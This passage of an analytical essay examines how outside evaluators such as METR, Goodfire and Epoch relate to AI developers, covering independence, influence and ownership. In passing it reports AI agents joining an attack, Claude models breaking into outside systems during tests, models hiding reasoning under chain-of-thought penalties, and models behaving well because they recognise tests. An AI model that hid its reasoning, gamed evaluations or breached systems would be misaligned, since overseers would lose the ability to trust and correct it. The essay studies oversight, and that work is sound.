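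OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved, and of how often the agents' working environments had reset. In one footnote, METR estimates how much activity was lost to these resets and says it thinks the estimate is too high, but its reasons are redacted. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If they failed to agree on an important one, the investigators could use this statement to warn readers.

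OpenAI's influence on the text went beyond redaction. Between 2 and 24 August, it returned comments or redactions on successive drafts four times. In response, the investigators corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Meanwhile, OpenAI was writing its own report, which drew on theirs and came out on the same day, so it could prepare its answer to their findings. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report in advance and couldn't check its claims against their evidence before it was published.

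The authors disclosed in a footnote that the worry about deterring future invitations had influenced their drafting. This worry resembles the fear of losing access that can lead an evaluator to stay silent, but it concerned every future investigation, not just their own. Guaranteeing METR's access to OpenAI would therefore have helped only a little, because another developer could still have read a harsh report and decided never to allow an inquiry. The worry would largely disappear only if developers had to admit investigators after a serious incident.

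It is hard to say how much the worry affected the report. The report describes roughly 700 agents joining an attack and explains at length why the investigators could have missed things. They acknowledge relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and say they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Investigators determined to protect OpenAI would have left much of this out. But OpenAI already had to admit that the attack had happened, so the report doesn't show how the same terms would work for a finding that the developer could still keep secret.

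Comparing the drafts could answer part of this question. The investigators sent OpenAI at least six versions between 1 and 21 August. A neutral reader with clearance to see them could list every change that weakened a finding, then sort the changes into corrected errors, protected secrets and softened language. If nearly all of them corrected errors, the footnote would look more careful than necessary. The drafts would not show any softening the investigators did before writing the first one, so the reader would also have to ask them what they had decided not to write.

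## How much findings change the developer's decisions

*Influence* is the degree to which an evaluator's findings change what the developer does. An evaluator can have either influence or independence without the other. A university researcher who discovers that a released model gives dangerous medical advice can tell anyone, but the developer may ignore the paper or never read it. A consultant under a non-disclosure agreement might persuade the developer to retrain the model, but couldn't tell the public that it had needed retraining.

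A developer might respond to a finding by rewriting a safety report, running a better test, repairing a safeguard or postponing a release. Most of the influence METR has documented is over reports and tests, and there is very little evidence that findings affect release decisions.

### Formal and real authority

Developers normally keep the right to decide what to do about a finding, so evaluators need another source of influence. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call that right *formal authority* and distinguish it from *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision.

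In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects are worthwhile. Some projects would be disastrous, so nobody wants to choose blindly. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she approves his proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough. The chance that the subordinate effectively decides is therefore

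(1 − E) × e,

where E is the chance that the boss is informed and e is the chance that the subordinate is.

Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of working out for itself how to fix a faulty monitor. An arm's-length evaluator with a 20% chance effectively decides only when it finds a fix and the developer doesn't, which is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of cases. If embedding raises the evaluator's chance to 70%, it effectively decides in 28% of cases, although the developer has given up no rights. Aghion and Tirole also show that an overloaded boss loses real authority. If a launch kept the developer's staff so busy that their chance fell to 30%, the embedded evaluator would effectively decide in 49% of cases.

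The model probably overstates an evaluator's influence over releases. In it, no project goes ahead when neither the boss nor the subordinate learns anything, but a developer that does nothing about a warning usually releases on schedule, as it wanted to anyway. Suppose the developer thinks the evaluator's warnings are right 40% of the time, and that a real flaw would cost it 10. Preventing the flaw is then worth 4 on average, so the developer would accept a patch that costs 1 but not a delay that costs 8. If working alongside the evaluator raised the developer's confidence to 90%, prevention would be worth 9 and the developer would accept the delay.

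Closeness can also raise that confidence for a bad reason, because people tend to trust those who agree with them. If an evaluator recommends only what the developer already intended to do, the developer will follow all its advice, but the evaluator will have had no influence.

### What a developer could owe an evaluator

An evaluator can influence a developer's decisions only as long as the developer is willing to listen. The table lists duties that an agreement could add for the developer, from least to most demanding. Some of these duties may already exist in unpublished contracts.

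| Duty on the developer | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Receive the report | Normal practice, since developers usually see a draft before publication |
| Answer it in writing | Anthropic has answered METR's questions in writing, but no known term requires it |
| Give it to the board | No known term requires it |
| Fix each problem or explain why not | OpenAI came close to this for its gpt-oss models, apparently by choice |
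| Delay the release | No known term requires it |
| Accept the evaluator's veto over release | No known term grants one |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has a power related to the third duty. It may request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but it had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A trust that requested a review would presumably be more likely to read it than a board that only received one.

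Under its agreements with METR, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews, but it has since given up that power over METR's embedded team. METR can only advise and publish, whereas bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators, work for an agency that can order a bank to change what it does.

The step from explaining to delaying is the largest, because someone else then affects the developer's timetable. A short automatic pause might be a reasonable compromise. If an evaluator reported a serious flaw just before a launch, the developer would wait ten days, answer in writing and then make its own decision. A veto would give the evaluator more power but also make it partly responsible for every model it allowed through, and a mistaken veto could keep a useful model off the market for months.

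Even the weaker duties might improve evaluations. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

The best evidence that an outside review changed something comes from Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised its models for writing down bad intentions in their chains of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour.

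Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. The question, the original answer and the correction are all on record, so it is hard to doubt that METR influenced the report.

METR also counted its objections to successive drafts. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. These totals are only a rough guide, since some issues in the final version were new.

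METR's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows more clearly what such revisions achieve. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, METR commented on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the draft on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous goals, although METR thought they could also arise at other stages of training. Between February and March, METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to produce such goals.

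These changes improved Anthropic's argument, but they didn't make the model any safer. METR's overall conclusion both times was that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also kept its two major objections, that the model might behave well because it recognised tests and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. In March, METR was still recommending that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. That would have changed how Anthropic operated and cost more than revising its written argument.

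The review also came too late to affect the release, because Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks. METR counted those weeks without a major incident as evidence that the risk was low. METR (2026) advised readers to rely on its review of the February draft, because that was the version it originally received.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In 2025, OpenAI let outsiders comment on its adversarial training experiments with gpt-oss-120b before it released the model. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent. OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group received them.

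OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations. For example, it added biology protocols with deliberate errors to the training data and published more information about how often the model refused requests. It adopted only two of the six recommendations for further evaluations. OpenAI listed the recommendations it had and had not adopted in the model card, and told METR why it had declined the others.

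METR's sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI may have had more reason to resist this recommendation than the ones it adopted, which gave it better evidence, because clear criteria would have let outsiders check what it concluded from that evidence.

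OpenAI had also set narrow limits on what METR could recommend. Each proposal had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, the results contributed to the company's decision to release the weights. METR's advice may have affected that decision indirectly by improving the experiments, but OpenAI might well have made the same decision without it.

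METR's discussion of the criteria originally mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference, which made METR's effect harder to trace. That policy is ordinary for a company, but comparing drafts is the most obvious way to find out what a reviewer changed.

### Automated research and high-stakes misalignment

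METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report uncovered a factual error. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of them believed the model had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic had followed up with the five who originally gave more worrying answers, but it disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR reported that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing answer as a no.

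METR dropped this objection from its updated review only because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. A count of dropped objections can therefore include some that the developer hasn't yet acted on.

The survey had a more serious weakness that rewording couldn't fix. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%". Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, they might have meant 1% or 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage.

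METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because METR's own tests and months of public use supported it. This verdict seems fair, but it puts little pressure on a developer, which can quote the agreement and put off responding to the criticism until its next report.

In May, METR argued that ruling out full automation of AI research wasn't enough, since AI systems that carried out all the research while humans chose its direction could still speed up progress dramatically. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research, a change listed in its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic may have taken METR's advice or changed the threshold for its own reasons.

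METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the first in October, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after reading Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. The review therefore shows Anthropic having some influence on METR, but it does not show METR's findings changing Anthropic's decisions.

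METR had much more access for the second section. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been crossed.

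That assessment came 113 days after the date it covered. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi. At twice the old pace, 113 days of progress would previously have taken more than seven months. Anthropic also applies its own policy, so METR's view doesn't oblige it to treat the threshold as crossed. Under a duty to fix or explain, Anthropic would have to accept METR's reading or explain why it rejects it.

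### Whether the review made the difference

A developer that changes something after a review might have made the same change without it. METR writes that Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report in response to METR's comments, but Anthropic's own stress-testing team reviewed the report too and may have raised some of the same points. Other outside experts commented on the gpt-oss experiments, and OpenAI may already have planned some of the changes that METR recommended.

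Developers could make it easier to judge how much an evaluator's findings change their decisions by giving a neutral party a dated list of planned changes before they read the evaluator's report. If five of OpenAI's nine changes had been on such a list, METR could have taken credit for at most four.

Counting adopted recommendations can also understate influence, because a developer may find problems while it prepares for a review. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed while assembling transcripts for METR in August, and this set led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts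 and found no others of similar severity. METR had not yet made any finding about the missing set, but Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for METR.

### Does embedding trade independence for influence?

Critics of embedding can argue that an evaluator can gain influence only by giving up some independence. They can reason that developers respond best to findings that arrive early, from people who understand their systems, and that embedded evaluators are more likely to produce such findings. But on this view, embedded evaluators also come to depend on their access and on good relations with the staff around them, so they criticise less freely because they have more to lose.

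The premise that outside evaluators have more influence when they are involved early is well supported. METR's early advice on gpt-oss changed OpenAI's experiments, but its reviews of Opus 4.6 came after the release and so couldn't affect it. Embedding evaluators at the developer should help them get involved earlier, although a developer can also give outsiders early access without embedding them.

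The argument is weaker where it treats closeness to the developer as the only way to influence it. An evaluator can also persuade customers, journalists or governments, who then put pressure on the developer. This works only if they believe the evaluator, so more independence gives an evaluator more influence in this way.

An evaluator that depends on a developer doesn't necessarily stay silent. METR published its disagreement about the threshold three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Anthropic would have looked very bad if it had punished METR so soon after promising openness.

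Defenders of embedding reply that publication rights and rotation can protect both independence and influence. An evaluator with publication rights can make a finding public even if the developer ignores it. However, the developer's staff may confide less in someone who can publish what they say, and the evaluator would then lose some of the information that gives it real authority.

Rotation replaces individual evaluators before they become too attached to the people they assess, but newcomers need time to learn. If each newcomer takes two months to become useful, a team whose members stay for a year loses a sixth of its working time. If they stay for four months, as Apollo's staff are due to at OpenAI, the team loses half. Rotation also doesn't reduce the evaluators' employer's wish to be invited back. Longer stays and a guaranteed term for the organisation would probably protect both independence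 and influence better than frequent rotation.

### Goodfire: assessor or contractor?

Goodfire could have more influence over OpenAI's models than any other embedded assessor, because its advice on training runs could change a model before anyone evaluates the finished version. That advice is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Much of this is the work of a contractor, who helps clients reach their goals and has done the job if they are satisfied. An assessor may have to tell outsiders things the client would rather they didn't hear. Goodfire could do both, for instance by helping to repair a training run and then reporting publicly that the repair had failed. But it would then be judging its own work, which auditors try to avoid because people are usually reluctant to report that their own advice was bad.

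The label matters because OpenAI presents the project as part of its programme of outside assessment. If OpenAI counted Goodfire's advice as an assessment of the finished model, the public would be relying on people who had helped to build that model. It would be more accurate to call Goodfire a contractor while it is helping to fix a training run, and better to have another organisation assess the result. METR is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If Goodfire works on the same run, METR could check whether the fixes worked, as long as OpenAI told it what Goodfire had changed.

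## Ownership and control rights

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire before making it one of its assessors. A purchase would have let OpenAI collect Goodfire's profits, choose its directors, direct its staff and decide what they could tell anyone else. A company can also hold some of these rights without the others. Meta owns almost half of Scale AI, which has ranked models from Meta and its rivals, but Meta has no vote there. OpenAI owns hundreds of maths problems that a separate organisation uses to test its models. Sometimes a person linked to an evaluator helps oversee a developer instead.

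### The case for owning the testers

An in-house team can test a model while it is still in training. If the model starts cheating on its tasks in week 3 of a 12-week training run, a team watching the run could catch this within days, and the engineers could go back to an earlier checkpoint. An outside evaluator that receives the finished model in week 13 might find the same problem, but fixing it properly could mean repeating about nine weeks of training.

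Employees can also run experiments that most outsiders lack the infrastructure for, such as the adversarial training that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss.

Owning evaluators could also give a developer more control over security. If each outside organisation had a 2% chance a year of leaking something serious, giving five of them access would add a risk of almost 10% a year. Buying the five wouldn't immediately make their staff more careful, but the developer could apply its own security rules to them and stop them working for competitors.

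This is a strong case for every developer to have an in-house team. It is a weaker case for relying on that team alone, because a manager who can start a test at short notice can also cancel it just as quickly. Many employees also own shares in their company. A tester with $2 million in shares loses $20,000 if her finding delays a release and cuts the company's value by 1%. She loses $600,000 if she concludes that the company shouldn't train its next model at all and its value falls by 30%. She may report both findings anyway, but reporting the second takes much more courage.

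A developer could reduce this pressure by paying its testers in cash and letting only the board dismiss the testing team's head. It could also share the team's criticism with outsiders, as Anthropic did when it showed METR an unredacted critique by its own stress-testing team. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to follow these rules, so these steps would weaken the credibility objection to in-house testing but not remove it.

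### OpenAI's approach to Goodfire

Goodfire tries to work out why AI models behave as they do by examining their internal computations. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when staff were struggling to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches.

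A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or finding another way to do business with it, according to IT之家's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, and the two sides never agreed on a sale. thezvi describes this as Goodfire turning OpenAI down, which seems fair, but the account comes from unnamed people, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever made a formal offer.

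Goodfire's reported reason was commercial, but it also bears on safety. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, other developers that used Goodfire's tools would have had to decide whether they still wanted to give the company access to their models. OpenAI could also have stopped Goodfire from working for anyone else. Only a few dozen organisations do this kind of work, so each purchase noticeably reduces the number available to other developers and governments, and the buyer has no reason to consider that loss when deciding what to pay.

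In November, OpenAI got much of what it wanted through a contract instead. If OpenAI had owned Goodfire, OpenAI's researchers would have trusted Goodfire's findings just as much, but the public would have had less reason to trust them, and OpenAI could have decided whether Goodfire published anything.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, IT之家 reports. At the February valuation, $1 million would buy 0.08% of the company, though Anthropic may own more because it invested earlier. The stake is far too small to give Anthropic any control, and OpenAI evidently didn't think it disqualified Goodfire. It would still be sensible for Goodfire to mention the investment in anything it publishes about OpenAI's models.

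### Buying a tool that customers use

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI applications, although the deal still had to close. The software attacks applications to find weaknesses, such as a chatbot leaking private data or an agent misusing its tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that want to run AI "coworkers".

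Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 staff and that more than 350,000 developers had tried its software. They said they were selling because OpenAI offered more resources and access to research on the models themselves, which is a version of the argument for integration. They also promised to keep the software open source and to keep supporting models from many companies.

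A customer might therefore use a tool owned by OpenAI to decide whether to buy OpenAI's model or a competitor's. The code is public, so somebody would probably notice if OpenAI deleted a test that its own models failed, and anyone could keep using the old version. It would be much harder to notice if OpenAI's staff spent more time inventing attacks that work on other companies' models. Researchers could check for this by counting the new attacks added each month before and after the purchase, and measuring how often they succeed against each company's models.

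Promptfoo mostly helps businesses test what they build, so its sale doesn't remove an outside check on OpenAI's frontier models the way a sale of METR or Apollo would.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI, best known for labelling the data developers use to train models, also runs evaluations through a research arm called SEAL. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes SEAL's rankings of 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, based on tests that Scale keeps private. Early in 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. When announcing the agreement, Scale described a plan in which "independent entities conduct the technical testing".

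A few months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the shares carry no voting rights and that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta, along with a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees.

Meta's rivals reacted within days. Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025 but intended to leave, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's revenue. Microsoft was also backing away, and a source said xAI wanted to leave. Customers often gave Scale confidential data and prototype products, and worried that Meta could learn what they were working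 on.

Some of Scale's customers may have left even without Meta's investment. OpenAI's finance chief said after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out, but told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, that it had begun to do so before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised data. Google had also spent more than a year looking for other suppliers, but Reuters' sources said that Meta's move led it to try to end all its key contracts with Scale.

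Scale tried to reassure its customers in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), which promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Wang would stay on Scale's board but recuse himself where conflicts arose. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said Meta had no preferential access to anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up’s independence after Meta deal*.

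Scale may well have kept all of these promises, but Google couldn't easily check and could hire another company instead. The rivals worried about their secrets, and the reports mention no accusation that SEAL favoured Meta. An embedded evaluator holds secrets at least as valuable as a data labeller's, so a similar stake in one would probably worry other developers even more.

### What a non-voting stake changes

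Meta's shares carry no votes, so it can't use them to choose Scale's directors, dismiss its chief executive or order SEAL to drop an unflattering result. The residual control rights stay with the shareholders who can vote. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported that Wang had kept control of Scale. If so, the restriction on Meta's shares is less reassuring, because the person who controls Scale now works for Meta. Tech Edition (2025) reports that Meta gained no additional board seat, but Wang is on the board, so Meta may not have needed one.

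Meta's stake gives it a share of Scale's gains and losses. If Meta stopped buying from Scale to punish it for a bad ranking, Meta would now bear 49% of any resulting fall in Scale's value, whereas before the deal it would have borne none. In this respect, the stake makes retaliation less attractive.

The pressure on Scale comes mainly from losing its other customers. Meta's stake in Scale doesn't directly reward it for praising Meta's models, since Scale doesn't own shares in Meta. But if a tester gets 20% of its revenue from one developer, and rivals that supply half of its revenue leave, that developer's share rises to 40% without the developer doing anything more. DeAngelo thought that an auditor's other clients keep it honest, but in this case those clients are the most likely to leave.

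These effects would remain even if Meta gave up all influence over Scale's decisions. A developer's promise not to vote its shares keeps it from giving the evaluator orders, but does little to reduce the evaluator's dependence on it. An evaluator that wanted to sell shares to a developer would do better to cap the stake at a few percent, keep the developer's staff off its board, and consult its other customers before signing.

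Nonprofits such as METR have no shares, so nobody can buy them this way. But a developer can get much of what makes an evaluator valuable by hiring its staff. Axios compares Meta's deal to Microsoft's with Inflection AI and Google's with Character.AI, in which the larger company took key people and technology without taking the rest of the business. If a developer hired the few people at an evaluator who best understood the developer's systems, the evaluator would still be independent but much less useful.

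### When the developer owns the test

A developer can also own a test without owning the evaluator. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems created by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. FrontierMath tests mathematical ability rather than danger, but a developer could obtain the same rights over a safety test.

Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems on these terms:

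| Right | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Owning the problems | OpenAI |
| Seeing the solutions | Epoch and OpenAI, except that Epoch would keep 50 solutions from OpenAI |
| Testing any company's model and publishing the score | Epoch |
| Sharing the problems with anybody else | Epoch, but only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Revealing that OpenAI was involved | Epoch, but only with OpenAI's permission |

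Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which it said had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, and Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, but didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers. This became public in January, after a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to email each other about the problems.

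Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later explained it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name the company. OpenAI's contract was therefore only part of the reason the mathematicians lacked information about the sponsor.

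Fortune (2025) also quoted Besiroglu as saying that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. A written promise would have been better, although several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. It could score many versions of a model on the problems and keep the best one.

The effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose 20 versions of a model would each solve 20% of such problems on average, and each is scored on 250 problems. Luck alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would score nearly 25% if their luck were independent. The real effect would be smaller because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same problems.

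Holding back 50 solutions helps, because the winning version's average on those problems would still be 20%. But with only 50 problems, the standard error is almost 6 points, so one run could easily miss a 5-point exaggeration or show one that isn't there. When Besiroglu apologised, Epoch was still developing these problems, and its lead mathematician said Epoch hadn't yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed it.

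Later evidence is more reassuring about OpenAI's conduct. Epoch added a harder set of 48 problems, called Tier 4, and gave OpenAI access to 28 of them with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, including five that OpenAI hadn't seen. That is 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of those OpenAI had access to. Training on the answers should have produced the opposite pattern, though the numbers are small and the two groups may not have been equally difficult.

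Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly and proactively. The 2026 edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, links to a statement about conflicts of interest and names OpenAI as a funder that still has exclusive access to some of the problems, so readers can take that advantage into account.

Another of Epoch's benchmarks avoids part of the problem because nobody has the answers yet, so no developer can get them in advance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the benchmark consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and a computer can check whether a proposed solution is right.

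OpenAI's rights mainly gave it an advantage over other developers, which couldn't practise on the same problems, and a say over which outsiders could inspect those problems. The rights never stopped Epoch from publishing a bad score for an OpenAI model. Control over who can inspect a test would matter more if the test were about biological weapons and a government institute wanted to rerun it. A developer that pays for such a test could let the evaluator own it in return for early access to part of it for a limited time.

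### Evaluators with power over a developer

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect company directors. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) expected the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. That same year, METR, then part of the Center, tested Anthropic's model Claude. Christiano left the trust in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute.

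Anthropic set up the trust so that its members would have no financial stake in the company, but subtler conflicts remain. A trustee may find it harder to believe bad news about a company whose directors he helped choose, and evaluators may hesitate to embarrass a company that their founder helps oversee. But a trustee who understands evaluations is also better placed to notice when a director is ignoring them. The conflict seems fairly mild, because choosing directors is several steps removed from deciding whether to release a model. The conflict would have been much worse if Christiano had stayed on the trust while working for the government's testing body, because Anthropic's competitors would have had good reason to object.

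Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee the following month. OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay model releases. Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI models.

If OpenAI wanted to buy tests from Gray Swan, Kolter could recuse himself from the decision. But if the committee had to rely on Gray Swan's results to decide on a release, he would have to either judge his own company's work or leave the committee without its chair, who may well understand the evidence best. He would also have a conflict whenever OpenAI considered giving access to one of Gray Swan's competitors, even if Gray Swan itself weren't involved.

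A good recusal rule for someone in this position would cover the choice of evaluators as well as purchases from his own company. OpenAI could then avoid most of the remaining difficulty by having other evaluators provide the main evidence for any release he votes on. For the rule to increase outsiders' trust, they would also need to know when he had recused himself.

### A seat on the board

An evaluator could have stronger rights than either of these cases gave it. The table compares three hypothetical forms.

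| Form | Access | Information | Incentives | Outside trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | The director can ask managers for records | Broad and early, but confidential | The director owes duties to the company | Rises if the director doesn't also write the evaluations |
| Special share with a veto | The evaluator can refuse approval until it gets access | Whatever it needs for its decision | The evaluator takes the blame for bad releases but gets little credit for good ones | High, unless the evaluator approves everything |
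| Joint ownership by developers | Each owner has a reason to let the evaluator in | The evaluator can compare companies | It can offend one owner more safely than all of them | Higher than with one owner, but lower than with none |

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that AI safety organisations could appoint some of a developer's directors, much as employees or customers do at some other companies. They recommend only one or a few seats for government appointees, which would give regulators information and a voice without control.

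One seat gives very little voting power. On a board of nine, one director's vote decides the outcome only when the other eight split evenly. If each of the eight independently had an 80% chance of favouring a release, they would split evenly less than 5% of the time. So the seat would be useful mainly for what the director could learn and the questions she could ask.

The evaluator's nominee couldn't publish what she learned. If she heard at a board meeting that a monitor had stopped working, she would have to keep it confidential, and her colleagues at the evaluator might then struggle to prove that they had found the same fault themselves. The evaluator would therefore do better to nominate someone from outside its staff and let that person act independently of it.

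### A share with a veto

A *golden share* gives its holder special rights, usually including a veto over certain decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention a controversial proposal to give banking regulators such shares in the most important banks. A golden share in an AI developer might let an evaluator block the release of a model.

In an invented example, a safe release is worth 10 to society and a seriously flawed one does 100 in damage. Releasing the model is worthwhile for society only if the chance of a serious flaw is below about 9%. A developer that gets the whole benefit but bears only 20 of the damage would gain from releasing it at any chance below 33%. The veto could therefore prevent some very bad release decisions.

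But the evaluator may be too cautious. If it felt responsible for the full 100 when a release went wrong, but got credit worth only 1 when nothing did, it would block any release with more than about a 1% chance of a flaw. It would rightly block models with a chance between 9% and 33%, but would also wrongly block those between 1% and 9%. Letting an independent panel overrule the veto would help if the panel cared about the benefits of a release as well as the harm.

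A legal right to veto a decision may also fail if the developer's staff and investors can go elsewhere. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal right to dismiss Altman. Microsoft quickly hired him, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think many of OpenAI's leading researchers and engineers would have followed if he had stayed at Microsoft. He returned as OpenAI's chief executive within a week, and directors who had voted against him left. An evaluator that vetoed a very profitable model could face similar pressure, so it would probably need support from a regulator or the developer's own employees to uphold its veto.

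### An evaluator with several owners

Developers could also own an evaluator together. If four developers each held a quarter, none could dismiss the evaluator's management alone, and none would have to give its secrets to a company owned by a single rival. The owners could share the cost of a secure laboratory that none of them would build for outsiders on its own.

Joint ownership protects an evaluator fairly well when it criticises a single company, but not when it criticises the whole industry. A report that criticised one owner might cost that company 20 and bring each of the other three 3 from new customers, so those three would be willing to keep the evaluator's management in place. A report that criticised something all four did, such as training models in a way that hides their reasoning, might cost each of them 5, and all four would then have a reason to replace the management.

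The owners could agree to give outsiders most of the seats on the evaluator's board, for fixed terms. A more radical alternative is for the developers' customers to own the evaluator. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that customers choose the directors of credit unions and mutual insurers. Businesses that depend on AI models would want to hear about a flaw that all the models shared, and they could pay for the evaluator through membership fees. They would care less about dangers that fall mostly on other people, such as a model that works well for its customers but also helps someone else make a weapon.

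## When law sets the terms

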